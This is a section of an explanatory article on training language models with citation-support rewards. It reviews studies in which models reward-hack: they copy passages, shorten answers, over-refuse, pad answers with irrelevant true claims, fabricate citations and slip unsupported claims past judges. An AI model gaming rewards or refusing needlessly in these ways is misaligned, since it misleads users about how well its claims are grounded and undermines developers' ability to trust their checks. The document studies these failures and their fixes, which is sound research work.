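A published report may have thousands of readers, so someone will probably open a bad link and complain, but most AI answers have only one reader, who usually won't open any links. The system therefore has to do the checking before the answer appears, and it should show which checks it made.

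### When a citation score becomes a training reward

Developers can also use the checks to train the model. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers, a program scores each one, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The model may learn to raise its score without doing what the score is supposed to measure, which is called reward hacking.

For WebGPT, published in 2021, OpenAI had people compare answers along with the quotations the model had collected from the web. It trained a reward model on their choices and used it to select the best of up to 64 answers. People preferred the selected answers to those written by human demonstrators 56% of the time. The developers warned that this kind of training could encourage the model to choose quotations that convince people rather than quotations that represent the evidence fairly.

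DeepMind's GopherCite (2022) supported its answers with word-for-word quotations. Raters judged 80% of its answers to one set of factual questions to be high quality. That share rose to 90% when the system answered only the two-thirds of questions on which its confidence was highest.

More recent projects often use judge models instead, which can score far more answers. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), for example, rewards research agents partly for the quality of the citations behind each claim, but gives the most weight to a list of criteria written for each question.

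**Copying and saying less.** Suppose that the reward is the share of sentences that the retrieved passages support. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, show why this encourages copying. Let ρ be the share of sentences that the model copies, s_c the share of copied sentences with support, and s_a the same share for sentences the model writes itself. The reward is then:

R = s_a + ρ × (s_c − s_a)

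In one dataset with human labels, 1.9% of copied sentences lacked support, compared with 12.2% of other sentences. At those rates, a model can raise its reward from about 92% to 95% by copying 70% of its sentences instead of 40%, even though the sentences it writes itself are no more reliable.

The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, on this reward. They also tried adding a penalty, either for drifting from the original model or for copying.

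| Training | Sentences with support | Copied words | Average length | Refusals | Expected short answers included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 38.8% | 74 words | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| Reward for support | 98.9% | 72.8% | 14 words | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| With a penalty for drifting | 92.3% | 39.2% | 60 words | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| With a penalty for copying | 92.0% | 11.8% | 37 words | 64.5% | 20.2% |

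All three versions scored higher than the original model but gave worse answers. With the copying penalty, the model declined most questions, and 67% of its sentences could be supported by the question alone. An example would be answering a question about storm damage in Averton with "A storm hit Averton."

Pham and colleagues then changed the training reward so that a sentence gets credit only if the passages support it, the question alone doesn't, and less than half of it consists of copied runs of five or more words. Training also compares each sentence with every other sentence written for the same question, so an empty sentence gains nothing from appearing in a good answer. Across four models and five sets of questions, these changes cut the error rate of the models' own sentences by 38% and produced 46% more supported ones (both medians). In a human check of one model's answers, the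 share of unsupported sentences fell from 33.2% to 24.8%.

The method can't recognize a close paraphrase as a copy, and the trained models also refused to answer less often when the passages didn't contain the answer. Copying can also be useful, since a reader may want an exact quotation.

**Refusing.** Rewarding honest refusals may discourage unsupported answers, but the size of the reward is hard to get right. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave a search agent a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.05 for refusing. With these rewards, answering earns more on average than refusing whenever the chance of being right is above 5%. But refusing is much easier to learn than searching, and without prior training on examples of searching, the model ended up refusing 99.9% of the questions.

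Training the model on examples first, then setting the refusal reward separately for each question, gave better results. The reward was higher for questions the model had usually got wrong before. Accuracy on the questions it chose to answer rose from 55.9% to 66.2%, while the share of all questions it answered correctly fell only from 55.2% to 52.9%.

A model can also raise its share of supported claims by adding true but irrelevant statements. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), a model rewarded for true and detailed answers, but not for relevance, added general statements that had little to do with the question. Its answers won only 36.9% to 43.5% of comparisons with the original model's. Adding a relevance reward to the one for factual accuracy raised the win rate to 54.4%.

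In a later replication, *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) trained the same base model with five published methods, including this one. With two exceptions on long answers, none did significantly better than the base model alone on a common set of tests. When the model was trained with this method, 36% of the biographies it wrote contained supported but irrelevant claims. The replication used a tenth of the original training, so it may understate what the method can do.

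**Paying for citations only when the answer is right.** Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*, use a stricter reward for search agents. A model breaks each training question into single facts, such as who founded a company that the question describes without naming. A fact counts only if the agent names the people or things involved, the pages it cites support the fact, and a chain of other supported facts connects it to the final answer. The reward is:

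reward = 0.7 × correct + 0.3 × correct × facts

Here "correct" is 1 or 0, and "facts" is the number of facts that count in an answer, divided by the highest such number among all answers to the same question. A correct answer with half as many of these facts as the top answer scores 0.85, and a wrong answer scores 0 however good its citations are. The software also reads at most 20 cited addresses, so an agent can't gain by citing everything it finds.

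On BrowseComp, a set of hard search questions, a small model trained this way got 17.5% right, compared with 14.7% when the reward depended only on the answer. When wrong answers could also earn the citation part of the reward, the score fell to 13.3%, lower than with no citation reward. Without the test for a connecting chain, the score was 15.1%, because agents learned to find people or places that fitted a single fact but had nothing to do with the answer. The main limitation is that this reward needs questions with known answers, and there is no answer key for questions about recent events such as last night's storm.

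**Inventing sources.** Some training may already encourage made-up citations. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) put 900 questions to models at different stages of training. The share of citations that were fabricated rose from 4.8% to 56.7% over the later stages, which teach a model to follow instructions and please people. Asking for citations also raised fabrication sharply in the fully trained models but not in the original base models. Naboulsi had predicted before collecting the data that fabrication would rise most on the questions where it was most tempting, but it didn't. The trained models may just be following the instruction to cite something, and Naboulsi's answer to the title's question is "possibly, but not proven".

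Software can prevent a model from inventing citations. *ATTRICITE* (2026) trains a small model to find the paper that a passage should cite, and accepts only papers that the model has retrieved from a scholarly index. The model can still choose the wrong paper.

Whatever the reward, the judge that trained the model should not also be the judge that accepts claims, because its error rates would change, as TRUE's did when Gao and colleagues used it to choose answers. If training made the unsupported claims subtle enough that the judge caught only 50% of them instead of 80%, the developer would see only a higher pass rate, but a passing citation would support its sentence with probability 0.82 instead of the 0.918 given at the start of this section. The whole chain would then hold with probability 0.77 for one claim and 0.07 for ten.
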